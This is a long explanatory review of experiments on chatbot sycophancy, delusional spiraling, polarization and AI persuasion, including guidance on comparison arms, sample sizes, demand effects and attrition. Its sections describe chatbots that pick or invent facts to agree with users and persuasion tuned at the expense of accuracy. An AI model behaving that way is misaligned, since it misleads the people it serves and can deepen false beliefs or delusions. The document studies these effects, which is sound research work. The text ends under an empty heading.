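An invented case shows how individual beliefs can change while the average stays the same. Each user thinks there is a 70% chance that the rule is "even numbers rising by two" and a 30% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Every example drawn from the first rule rises by two, but only 20% of those drawn from the second do. The chatbot draws each user's example from the rule that user guesses, and 70% of users guess the first. As a result, 76% of users see an example that rises by two (all of the 70% who guess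 the first rule and a fifth of the other 30%), and their belief in the wrong rule rises from 70% to 92%. The remaining 24% see an example that rules it out, so their belief in it falls to zero. Average belief in the wrong rule is still 70%. If the chatbot drew examples from the true rule instead, only 20% of users would see one that rises by two, and the average would fall to 18%.

As with the six users, a study that reported only the mean shift would find no effect, even though most users would have become more confident in the wrong rule.

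In the experiment, people who saw examples from a random list found the rule five times as often as those using default GPT-5.1, which had no instruction on choosing examples. But the random-list group became less confident, while the default group became more confident. A developer who compared the two versions by users' confidence would choose the default, even though its users found the rule less often.

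The harm is clearer among people who never found the rule. Their certainty rose by 10.5 points when the chatbot chose examples to fit their guesses and fell by 15.8 points when it chose examples to contradict them. However, the certainty rating does not quite match the theory, which is about belief in a single hypothesis. Participants rated whatever guess they held in that round, so the change from the first round to the third may compare two different guesses.

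Uneven attrition could change the size of the drop in the main result, but not its direction. Even if everyone in the random-list arm who gave no final rating had become more certain by the full 100 points, average certainty in that arm would still have fallen by about 32 points, rather than 56.8.

Batista and Griffiths also conclude that default GPT-5.1 has the same effect as a chatbot instructed to confirm guesses, but this conclusion has less support. They counted the two discovery rates as equivalent if they differed by less than 11.9 percentage points, even though the rates were only 5.9% and 8.4%. Certainty rose by 5.4 and 9.5 points, and the margin for equivalence was 11.3 points. The data do not show that the two chatbots differ, but a meaningful difference could fall within margins this wide.

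A shift towards more extreme ratings is not by itself evidence of harm, because certainty can rise along with accuracy. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who consulted the assistant made errors that were 0.12 standard deviations smaller on tasks with a correct answer, and they became more confident in their answers. In Wu and colleagues' fact-checking task, where the AI was always right, the share of participants on the correct side rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and their ratings moved towards the ends of the scale.

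### A model of delusional spiraling

Some people come out of long chatbot conversations highly confident in outlandish beliefs, such as having made a fundamental discovery in mathematics. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al.) models how this could happen to a perfectly rational user. The user considers one yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The true answer is yes, and the user starts out 50% confident in it. Each round of the conversation has four steps.

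1. The user voices an opinion at random, in proportion to their belief. Someone who is 70% sure the answer is no says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately receives two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of pointing to yes (it would be 2/5 if the true answer were no).
3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial reply picks one at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the user's opinion, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
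4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

Each report multiplies or divides the user's odds by 1.5 (3/5 divided by 2/5). The user becomes at least 99% sure of the wrong answer once reports pointing to no outnumber those pointing to yes by 12. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral. They simulate 10,000 conversations for each level of sycophancy and count how often it happens within 100 rounds. It almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. It is significantly more common when 10% of replies are sycophantic, and it happens to half the users when all replies are.

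The model's arithmetic also shows how a chatbot can mislead with true facts alone. If the chatbot always picks the more agreeable of its two facts, a user who voices the wrong view hears support for it 64% of the time, because only one of the two facts has to support that view. An impartial chatbot would give such support only 40% of the time. Once the user's belief in the wrong answer passes about 71%, most of the facts they hear will support it. A user who starts at 50% will pass that threshold after hearing three more facts for the wrong answer than for the right one.

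Warning users helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who know that the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimate how often from its replies. Catastrophic spirals became much rarer, but they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that level, the flattery was so obvious that users learned to discount it. These users were more vulnerable to a chatbot restricted to true facts than to one that invented facts, probably because the selective use of true facts is harder to detect.

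United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* describes Chandra and colleagues' work as a "formal mathematical proof", but the results come from simulations with settings that the researchers say they fixed arbitrarily. They report that other settings change how often spirals occur but not the overall pattern. Based on SycEval, they estimate that 50% to 70% of real assistants' replies are sycophantic. Most of the cases that SycEval counted were changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so this estimate is a poor guide to how often assistants choose evidence to please the user.

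The simulated user has no friends, doctor or search engine to consult. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), a later mathematical model, adds evidence from outside the conversation and finds that strong enough evidence can reverse a spiral. The simulated user also never forgets, so a fact from the first round still counts fully in the hundredth.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people, most of whom had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion. Delusional messages from the chatbot helped predict delusional messages from the user. The influence of any one message halved in less than one user turn, but it could build up if the chatbot kept endorsing delusions. The participants came from media contacts and a support group for people who felt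 chatbots had harmed them. There was no comparison group, so the logs can't show that the chatbots caused the delusions. The study also measured what people typed, which may differ from what they believed.

Conlon and Schwardmann's more reassuring theory, in which users allow for the assistant's slant, is compatible with the spiraling model because it describes an average, while the spiraling model describes a small group at the extreme. If one user in 1,000 went from 50% to 99% certainty in a falsehood, the mean would rise by only 0.05 percentage points. To detect such cases, researchers need to count the people who cross a threshold. An experiment with 1,500 participants would include only one or two such people on average.

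### Who decides which changes are harmful?

If the six users were judging a question with a settled answer, such as whether sugar makes children hyperactive, a researcher could say which of them had moved towards the evidence. This weakens the objection that a developer that calls a change in belief harmful might only be disagreeing with the new belief. Knowledge tests also rely on settled facts. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measured what people in the United States and India knew about a political issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot, and measured their confidence separately.

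Questions about the future let researchers measure accuracy without deciding the answer themselves. *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) asked 991 people to forecast six events and scored them once the outcomes were known. People with either of two advanced assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than people with a weaker model that made no predictions. One of the two was told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen, yet it still helped. Researchers grading the assistants' replies would have marked that one down for its reasoning. The comparison between the two advanced assistants depended heavily on one question. Without it, the better-instructed assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

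Deciding whether polarization is harmful is harder. A smaller gap between people's beliefs could mean that they have learned the same facts, or that the assistant has made them all think alike. Thinking alike could make a crowd's average forecast less accurate, because the average is usually most accurate when members make different mistakes. Schoenegger and colleagues tested for this and found no consistent sign that the assistants made the crowd's forecasts worse.

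Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that AI advice "tends to improve rather than harm judgment", but only seven of their 30 tasks have a correct answer. In one of the others, participants rated their support for a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 and cause 10% inflation. On tasks without a correct answer, the main sign of improvement was that people felt more confident they had chosen what was best for them. People can feel more confident without having learned anything, as in the number puzzle. If a generous person and a selfish person end up giving similar amounts to a stranger, the smaller gap between them doesn't show which of them, if either, made a better choice.

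When people disagree about values, researchers can measure how well users understand the disagreement. They can ask users to write the best case for a view they reject, then ask people who hold that view to judge whether the case represents it fairly. This is sometimes called an ideological Turing test. An assistant that explained the other side's reasons might improve users' scores even if nobody changed their mind, while one that only agreed with users probably would not.

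Other studies use questionnaires. *AI Chat Assistants can Improve Conversations about Divisive Topics* (2023) tested a tool that suggested more considerate wording to people arguing online. The researchers predicted that people would feel better understood and acknowledge opposing views more readily, but that their policy attitudes would not change. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) measured perspective-taking and critical reflection as well as any change of position. Participants can easily guess which answers to such questions look good, so testing whether they can state the other side's case gives stronger evidence.

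These measures also rest on a value judgment, that understanding opponents is valuable, and some people have good reasons to feel no warmth towards a view that threatens them. The measures work badly for settled facts too, because an assistant that gave both sides equal time could leave users better at arguing for a falsehood and less sure of the truth.

Researchers can also compare how an assistant affects people who begin on different sides. Suppose it makes both supporters and opponents of a tax more favourable to it. The developer would have reason to investigate without deciding whether the tax is a good idea, because a product with a billion users could be shifting public opinion in one direction. The shift might still be legitimate if both groups had learned something true about the tax, so the developer would need to read the transcripts to see what the assistant told them.

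## Choosing what to compare the assistant with

Suppose a developer randomly assigns some people to discuss a proposed tax with the default assistant, the version that ordinary customers use, and others to do one of several other activities for the same few minutes. The developer then measures how extreme everyone's answers are. If the score is 17 among people who used the default assistant, the estimated effect depends on which other group's score the developer subtracts from it.

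| Comparison arm | Extremity in that arm | Effect of the default assistant | Question answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No assistant | 20 | −3 | Does using the assistant change people's views? |
| Unrelated chat with the assistant | 19 | −2 | Does discussing this topic matter, apart from the chatting? |
| Human adviser | 18 | −1 | Is it a good substitute for asking a person? |
| Web search | 17 | 0 | Is it a good substitute for looking things up? |
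| Previous version | 16 | +1 | Did the latest update make a difference? |
| Neutral assistant | 14 | +3 | What does the default's way of treating users add? |

The default assistant lowers extremity by 3 points compared with no assistant and raises it by 3 points compared with a neutral one. Both are correct treatment effects, so the developer and a critic could both be truthful if the developer advertised that its product moderates people's views and the critic replied that its flattery makes them more extreme.

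### What each comparison isolates

A control group with no assistant shows what people would have thought without one. Comparing it with the group that used the assistant measures the effect of the whole conversation, including the information, the flattery, the extra minutes of thought and the effort of putting a view into words. If the control group instead chats with the assistant about something unrelated, such as pets, both groups spend the same time and do the same amount of typing, so the difference between them is the effect of discussing the topic. But few people would otherwise have spent that time on an unrelated chat, so this comparison is better for finding causes than for predicting what a product does in ordinary life.

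A neutral assistant discusses the topic without taking the user's side. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing, with the same tone and formatting instructions as the sycophantic assistant. The researchers made it their main comparison, rather than an assistant that challenges people, because being challenged may have effects of its own.

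*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Participants talked to a chatbot that reinforced their views, opposed them or gave a balanced account, and then discussed the topic with another person. The rate of agreeing expressions in that discussion was 49% after the reinforcing chatbot, 39% after the balanced one and 31% after the opposing one. The reinforcing chatbot therefore raised agreement by 10 points compared with the balanced chatbot, but by 18 compared with the opposing one, because the opposing chatbot lowered agreement by 8 points relative to the balanced one.

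Neutrality is hard to define when the facts are settled. If a neutral assistant gave equal space to both sides of the question of whether sugar makes children hyperactive, an accurate assistant would look extreme by comparison.

A developer deciding whether to release an update would naturally compare it with the previous version of the model. The differences are likely to be small, and detecting a 1-point effect takes about nine times as many participants as detecting a 3-point effect. Small changes can also accumulate. If each of ten updates raised extremity by 1 point, no single comparison would look alarming, but after the tenth update the model would be 10 points worse than the original.

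A human adviser is the right comparison when the assistant replaces one, for instance when someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel instead of calling a friend. This comparison is difficult to arrange because advisers differ and participants may write differently to a person than to a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues used human answers as a baseline for the models' replies, but their participants talked to either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI (Stanford University, 2026).

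In all of these designs, chance decides only which arm a person joins. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a hypothetical 40-year-old therapist and 22-year-old internet troll assigned to the same uncivil chatbot. They will probably have very different conversations. The experiment measures the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, but it can't measure the effect of the uncivil remarks without further assumptions. Similarly, if a researcher compares people within one arm who received more flattery with those who received less, the two groups may differ in other ways that affect their beliefs.

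### Assistants and web search

For factual questions, many people would use a search engine if they had no assistant. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. They asked 1,147 UK residents to rate true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 on a 7-point scale. Each person then researched two of the four topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. About half used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) for the research, and the rest used a search engine.

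In this design, the topics that a person did not research show how ratings change without research, and the search group shows what people learn without a chatbot. On researched topics, people became better at telling true statements from false ones, by 0.26 on the study's scale of effect sizes. The difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes, and search users took about 20.

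Luettgau and colleagues decided in advance to treat any difference under 0.05 in either direction as negligible. They count the result as further evidence of equivalence because the interval encloses that range, but showing equivalence requires the interval to lie inside the range. The interval is so wide that the chatbots' benefit could be anywhere from about a third smaller than that of search to about 50% larger. The data are better evidence that the difference isn't large than that there is none.

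The same experiment also measured political opinions. Researching a topic moved people towards progressive statements and away from conservative ones, by 0.23 compared with topics they had not researched. People who used a search engine moved by almost the same amount as those who used a chatbot (the difference was 0.02), so most of the shift probably came from researching the topics, whichever tool people used. Without the search group, the shift would have looked like evidence that chatbots push their users to the left.

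*Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary for the public, says that chatbots left people "better informed, not worse". That is true compared with doing no research, but people who used search were about as well informed as those who used chatbots. The summary also notes that the study covered one country and one election, with short sessions and a handful of models.

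### Two experiments with opposite headlines

Two of the largest experiments on sycophancy appear to contradict each other. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked briefly with GPT-4o, most of them about gun control. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the four chatbots used: one with no special instructions, one told to validate the participant's view, one told to question it, and a control that talked about owning dogs and cats. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and asked about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

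*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025), which covers the September 2025 version, reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control chat. Iyer does not say what the two increases were measured against. If that was also the control chat, the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots differed by about 5 points in extremity, almost twice the sycophantic chatbot's effect alone. GPT-4o without instructions did not significantly raise extremity, though the researchers had predicted it would.

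Conlon and Schwardmann found that AI advice had a moderating effect. Each participant completed ten of the 30 decision tasks. For each task, they said which way they leaned, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for two and a half to four minutes. One version of the chatbot imitated an ordinary product such as ChatGPT. The other had an extra instruction to help users "feel confident in the way they're leaning". With both versions, the suggested opening message included which way the participant leaned.

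The extra instruction increased the share of the chatbot's considerations that supported the user's leaning from 62% in the ordinary version to 77%. The gap between the final decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions depended on which chatbot they used.

| Arm | Gap between opposite leanings (standard deviations) |
| --- | --- |
| No chat | 1.03 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.81 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 |

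Compared with no chat, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.22 and the more sycophantic one had no detectable effect. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one widened the gap by 0.18. As in the invented tax experiment, the choice of comparison changes the conclusion about the same chatbot, here from no detectable harm to clear harm.

The estimated effect was a narrowing in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginal evidence of widening was one in which people stated how much they would pay for two bags of coffee. The size of the overall effect is less certain, because three of the tasks were yes-or-no choices, and when nearly everyone in a group already gives the same answer, the group can't move much further toward it. When Conlon and Schwardmann scored those three tasks by how certain people were instead, the overall effect fell to 0.13.

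Most experts had expected the opposite. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push people further apart. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that asking the researchers about sycophancy just before this forecast may have made them more pessimistic. Only 2.4% predicted both that the ordinary chatbot would narrow the gap and that adding sycophancy would counteract this.

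### Explaining the difference

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing a chatbot that researchers told to flatter with one that behaves as products do. Rathje and colleagues and Conlon and Schwardmann each tested both an ordinary model and a sycophantic one, as Batista and Griffiths did in their number puzzle. Neither team found an average shift towards the extremes with ordinary models. With sycophantic models, Rathje and colleagues found a rise in extremity, while Conlon and Schwardmann found no change compared with no chat. The effect of adding sycophancy is clear in the decision tasks, where the two chatbots differed significantly. It is less clear in the political experiment, because a significant rise with the sycophantic chatbot and a non-significant one with the ordinary chatbot do not establish that the two differ.

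The ordinary chatbot is also the better guide to current products. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models, including those behind the leading products of September 2026. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, but about three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and all were less sycophantic than the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. The test covered only the first reply, so it can't rule out that products become more sycophantic in long conversations or when they remember a user's past chats.

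The subject matter may explain some of the remaining difference. People have often held their views on abortion or gun control for years and share them with friends and family, whereas few participants would have had a settled opinion on how to divide a budget between two goods. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer, but none of their tasks was a partisan dispute, and they accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are involved.

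Politics alone does not seem to be enough, though. In another trial with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Belief in true and false political statements changed by about as much as it did with the ordinary GPT-4o. This does not contradict Rathje and colleagues, who measured a different outcome. Luettgau and colleagues also measured what they called extremism, but they counted only people who switched sides, not those whose views grew stronger.

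The comparison arms probably explain little of the difference. One team's control group chatted about pets and the other's had no chat, but neither group received information about the topic. Conlon and Schwardmann also checked whether extra time to think mattered, and found that longer conversations did not bring people closer together, but this is a weak test because every conversation lasted between two and a half and four minutes. The choice of outcome could matter more than the control. If someone who leans towards a tax goes from 55 to 35 on a 100-point scale, the gap between the two camps narrows, but that person's answer is now 15 points from the middle instead of 5.

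#### Information and flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann think the ordinary chatbot brought people's views closer together mainly by giving them information. In their transcripts, the share of supporting arguments was the best predictor of how far opposite camps converged, and flattery was the weakest. The camps also converged more when the chatbot stated more objective facts. This evidence is only suggestive, because conversations that contain more facts may differ in other ways.

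Two other experiments randomly assigned the separate parts of sycophancy. In the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, with 1,183 people, some of the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots gave facts, while others only validated or disagreed. Among the chatbots that gave facts, the sycophantic ones left people more extreme than the disagreeable ones did. Iyer reports no difference among those that gave none. This experiment had no arm with an ordinary chatbot, so it can show which part of sycophancy matters but not how today's products compare.

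*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), posted in August, tested the separate effects of an assistant's slant and tone on attitudes to ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates in order of preference. The assistant's information favored either supporters or opponents, and its tone was either neutral or highly sycophantic, which made four arms. The slant had a strong effect on people's attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller but significant effect. People who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less susceptible to both. Syracuse University hosts what appears to be the experiment's chat page, which asks participants for three to five exchanges and labels the two tones "high flattery" and "low flattery".

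In this experiment the assistant's side did not depend on the user's, so the flattery was praise added to a fixed argument. An assistant that adjusts its facts to suit each user is sycophantic in a different way, and results from Rathje and colleagues suggest that adjusting the facts, rather than the praise, makes views more extreme. The strong effect of slanted information also comes from comparing two opposite slants. If each slant moved people equally far from where balanced information would have left them, the reported effect is twice the effect of either slant alone.

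Although 62% of the ordinary chatbot's points supported the user, users moved the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that opposing points carried more weight than supporting ones. They propose that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose people have learned that an assistant usually gives six points in their favor and four against. They learn nothing from a reply with that mix, but they take four in favor and six against as a warning. A chatbot with the extra instruction gives nearly everyone eight in favor and two against, which encourages users who still expect six and four. The theory explains why the ordinary chatbot could inform people and why extra sycophancy cancelled the benefit. It also fits the finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

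Evidence from the political experiments counts against this theory. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who don't notice a slant are unlikely to correct for it. Users may be better at discounting praise for their approach to a budgeting problem than agreement with their politics, but neither study tested this.

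The two studies also seem to disagree about what users like, and this time their different comparison chatbots explain why. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to ones that challenged their beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann compared two chatbots that both took the user's side, and people rated the more sycophantic one slightly less useful (by 0.07 on a 5-point scale) and less enjoyable (by 0.03). People may dislike being contradicted but not want more flattery than they already get.

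#### The missing neutral arm

Neither team included an assistant designed to be neutral, so neither measured directly whether ordinary sycophancy leaves people more extreme than a neutral assistant would. Conlon and Schwardmann's results allow a rough estimate. Across their tasks and chatbots, each additional percentage point of supporting considerations went with a gap about 0.011 standard deviations wider. If that relationship stayed linear down to an even balance, 12 points below the ordinary chatbot, a neutral assistant would narrow the gap by about 0.35 standard deviations instead of 0.22. The ordinary chatbot would then moderate beliefs compared with no assistant but polarize them, by about 0.13 standard deviations, compared with a neutral one. This estimate extrapolates beyond the chatbots they tested and treats a correlation as a cause, so it could easily be wrong. An experiment comparing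 no assistant, an ordinary one and a neutral one could measure the effect directly.

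## Running an experiment on a single conversation

A team that has chosen an outcome and a comparison can test the effect of a single conversation in seven steps. Each step tends to go wrong in a particular way, and a careful reader can find signs of most of these failures.

| Step | Usual failure | How it shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Preregister the plan | Researchers choose the main outcome after seeing the data | The paper's main outcome is not the registered one |
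| 2. Recruit participants | The panel differs from the assistant's users | Weighting the sample to match the population changes the result |
| 3. Measure the outcome | The question commits people to an answer or gives away the aim | People who skip the early question respond differently to the assistant |
| 4. Assign people to arms at random | The arms differ from the start | Earlier answers differ between arms by more than chance would explain |
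| 5. Hold the conversation | The topic is one that few people would have raised | The effect shrinks in ordinary use |
| 6. Measure the outcome again | Demand effects: people give the answer they think the researchers want | Hinting at a different aim changes the answers |
| 7. Analyze everyone assigned | Attrition: people leave before the final question | One arm is missing more answers than another |

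*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three large experiments with UK adults that followed this procedure. Each participant received a political proposal at random, answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Most then talked to a chatbot that argued for the proposal. Participants in the control group mainly chatted about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. Conversations could last two to ten turns, and the political ones averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Everyone then answered the three questions again.

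### Planning and recruiting

A preregistration is a dated public document in which researchers name their main outcome and analysis before they collect data. They can still run other analyses, but readers can tell which ones were added later. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues registered a single estimate of how persuasion grows with model size, and labeled the separate estimates for open and commercial models as additions.

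The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Its users are not a random sample of the public, so the team reweighted the data to match the UK census on age, sex and education, and the results barely changed. Weighting can correct only for traits that researchers have recorded. Everyone in the study had also passed a short writing test, so the results are weak evidence about people who would struggle to type to a chatbot. The test came before random assignment, so it narrowed the population without unbalancing the groups. Attention checks should come before assignment for the same reason.

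Asking for people's views before the conversation makes the estimate more precise, but it may also change how they respond to the chatbot. Someone who has just written a paragraph defending a view may be slower to abandon it, or may realize that the researchers are looking for a change. The control arm also answers twice, so comparing the arms cancels out the effect of answering twice, but not any change in how people respond to the chatbot. A team can check for such a change by skipping the early question for a random subset of participants.

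### Calculating the sample size

Even if an assistant has no effect, the averages of two arms will differ a little by chance. The typical size of that chance difference is the standard error, σ√(2/n), where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people in each arm. A result is significant at the usual 5% level if the observed difference is at least 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it, because chance would push their estimates below the line. To find it 80% of the time, which researchers call 80% power, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the difference δ equal to 2.8σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

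n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / δ² = 15.68 × σ² / δ².

For a 2-point difference on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, n is 15.68 × 625 / 4, or 2,450 people per arm.

Adjusting for people's earlier answers reduces this number. Much of the variation in final answers comes from differences in people's initial views, and a regression can remove that part. If earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8, the remaining standard deviation is 25 × √(1 − 0.8²), or 15. The study then needs 15.68 × 225 / 4, or 882 people per arm. Subtracting each person's earlier answer from the later one instead would require 980 per arm. If the team uses regression and expects 5% of participants to leave, it needs to recruit about 930 per arm to end up with 882.

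These figures are realistic. In their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared about 6,700 people who talked to GPT-4o with 5,900 in the control arm, and estimated its effect with a standard error of 0.26 points. This implies a remaining standard deviation of about 15.

Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the required number to 3,528 per arm. Detecting an effect of 0.43 points, which the same team found for personalizing arguments, would take about 19,000 per arm.

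A study that is too small can also exaggerate the effects it finds. With 200 people per arm and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 1.5 points, so a positive estimate must be at least 2.94 points to be significant. If the true effect is 2 points, every significant positive result will overstate it by at least 47%.

Published sample-size calculations are worth checking. In an earlier version of their paper on sycophancy and personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote that they aimed for 800 participants in their live-chat experiment to detect a d of 0.1 or more. By the formula above, they would need 1,568 people in each of the two arms, and 800 people in total are enough to reliably detect only a d of about 0.2 or more. The mistake did little harm because the experiment's two main effects were larger, at roughly 0.6 and 0.25, judging by their confidence intervals.

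### Topics that nobody chose

Participants in these experiments discuss a subject because researchers pay them to, so the experiments measure only the effect of having the conversation. To estimate the effect on the public, researchers also need to know what share of users would ever have such a conversation. If a conversation shifts opinion by 5 points and 2% of users have one, the average shift across all users is 0.1 points.

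In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) compared a single persuasive conversation with eight weeks of occasional persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 US voters to three arms of an experiment on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In one arm, the assistant people used for everyday tasks argued against their view for eight weeks, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. In another, people used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks, then had one assigned conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The single conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of occasional persuasion moved them by 0.034.

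Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge the same limit. They found that long conversations full of information were the most persuasive, but they doubt that many people would keep up such conversations about politics without being paid.

### Answers that please the researcher

Random assignment doesn't remove demand effects. Someone who has just heard a chatbot argue for a carbon target can guess which answer would count as a success, while someone in the control arm who has been talking about cats can't. If the first person moves the slider a few points out of politeness, the researchers will count those points as persuasion.

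One test is to tell people what the chatbot is for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) did this in an experiment with 1,500 people and reports that participants changed their views less when they knew the chatbot was meant to persuade them. If they had mainly been trying to oblige, that knowledge should have made the change larger. But a warning also puts people on their guard, and the extra resistance could hide some change made out of politeness.

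Participants may report a change in their views to please the researchers, even if the chatbot didn't persuade them. To measure this separately from the chatbot's effect, researchers can tell a random half of participants that they expect the conversation to raise support for a policy, and tell the other half that they expect it to lower support. The difference in average support between the two halves shows how far people will shift their answers to match an expectation. If that difference is much smaller than the chatbot's measured effect, politeness alone can't explain the effect.

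Participants' wish to please the researchers is less likely to distort a comparison between two persuasive chatbots than a comparison with a control arm, because both chatbots give participants the same clue about what the study is testing. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 3.5 points further than an August 2024 version, and a wish to please would probably have affected both arms about equally. Asking participants again weeks later also helps, since by then they have less reason to repeat a polite answer.

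### People who leave

Attrition can undo random assignment. If 5% of one arm leaves, and those people would have answered 20 points lower than the rest, the arm's average will be one point too high, which is half of the 2-point effect in the sample-size example.

In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.1% of people in the control arm and 3.1% of those who talked to GPT-4o gave no final answer, compared with 10.6% of those who talked to the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The paper doesn't establish why, but people may have left because the smallest model could barely hold a conversation. The team filled in each missing answer with the same person's earlier one, which assumes that people who left had not changed their minds. The estimated effect of the smallest model fell from 1.24 to 1.13 points, GPT-4o's fell from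 8.43 to 8.15, and the main conclusions still held. This check is convincing when few people leave, but when far more leave one arm than another, as in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, researchers also need to check how the result would change if the missing people had moved in the opposite direction from those who stayed.

Analyzing everyone as assigned also means keeping people who stayed but barely received the treatment. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive assistant never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. Dropping them would undo the random assignment, because people who talk to an assistant about jobs and money may differ from those who don't. The effect of 0.034 is therefore calculated from everyone.

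Researchers can still estimate the effect on the people the assistant reached. If the persuasive instruction changed nothing for those who never saw the topic, the whole effect came from the other 60%, and dividing 0.034 by 0.6 gives about 0.06 standard deviations, still far below 0.36. Most of the gap must therefore come from something other than missed opportunities, such as a passing remark being less persuasive than a sustained argument.

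### What made chatbots persuasive

The published abstract by Hackenburg and colleagues gives the number of participants as 76,977, which is the sum of those who gave a final answer in each of the three studies (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812). Many people took part in more than one study. Judging by Prolific account numbers, there were 42,357 individuals. The chatbots held more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, a higher number than the participant total because the first study included two chats.

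Repeat participants matter little for the statistics, because the team estimated most effects within one study at a time, but they are a bigger concern for demand effects. At the end of each study, the researchers told participants that they were testing whether AI could change political views, so people who came back for a later study had good reason to suspect its purpose.

The experiments covered 19 models and 707 political proposals. The researchers varied the model's size, its later training, its instructions and the information it had about the user. They also had a search-enabled version of GPT-4o rate the accuracy of all 466,769 checkable claims the chatbots made.

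| Change to the chatbot | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten times the training computation (open models) | +1.8 | +5.0 |
| Training to imitate successful conversations (open models) | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Choosing each reply with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of the older version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
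| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | +2.3 | −10 to −16 (newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5) |

For comparison, the average persuasive effect was 9.4 points. Giving the chatbot information about the user, such as their age, politics and reasons for their view, added 0.43 points. This personalization, the feature many people fear most, had a smaller effect than any of the significant changes in the table.

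A model's size affected its persuasiveness less than its later training did. Among the open models, which the team had tuned for conversation in the same way, larger models were reliably more persuasive. Among commercial models, the link was too uncertain to establish (+0.3 points per tenfold increase, interval −1.2 to 1.9), because each company trains its models differently. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, yet they differed in persuasiveness by more than the 3.2-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computation.

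Later training also helped small models catch up. The reward model scored a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring one. Hackenburg and colleagues note that this raised the effect of a model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models.

#### Persuasion and accuracy

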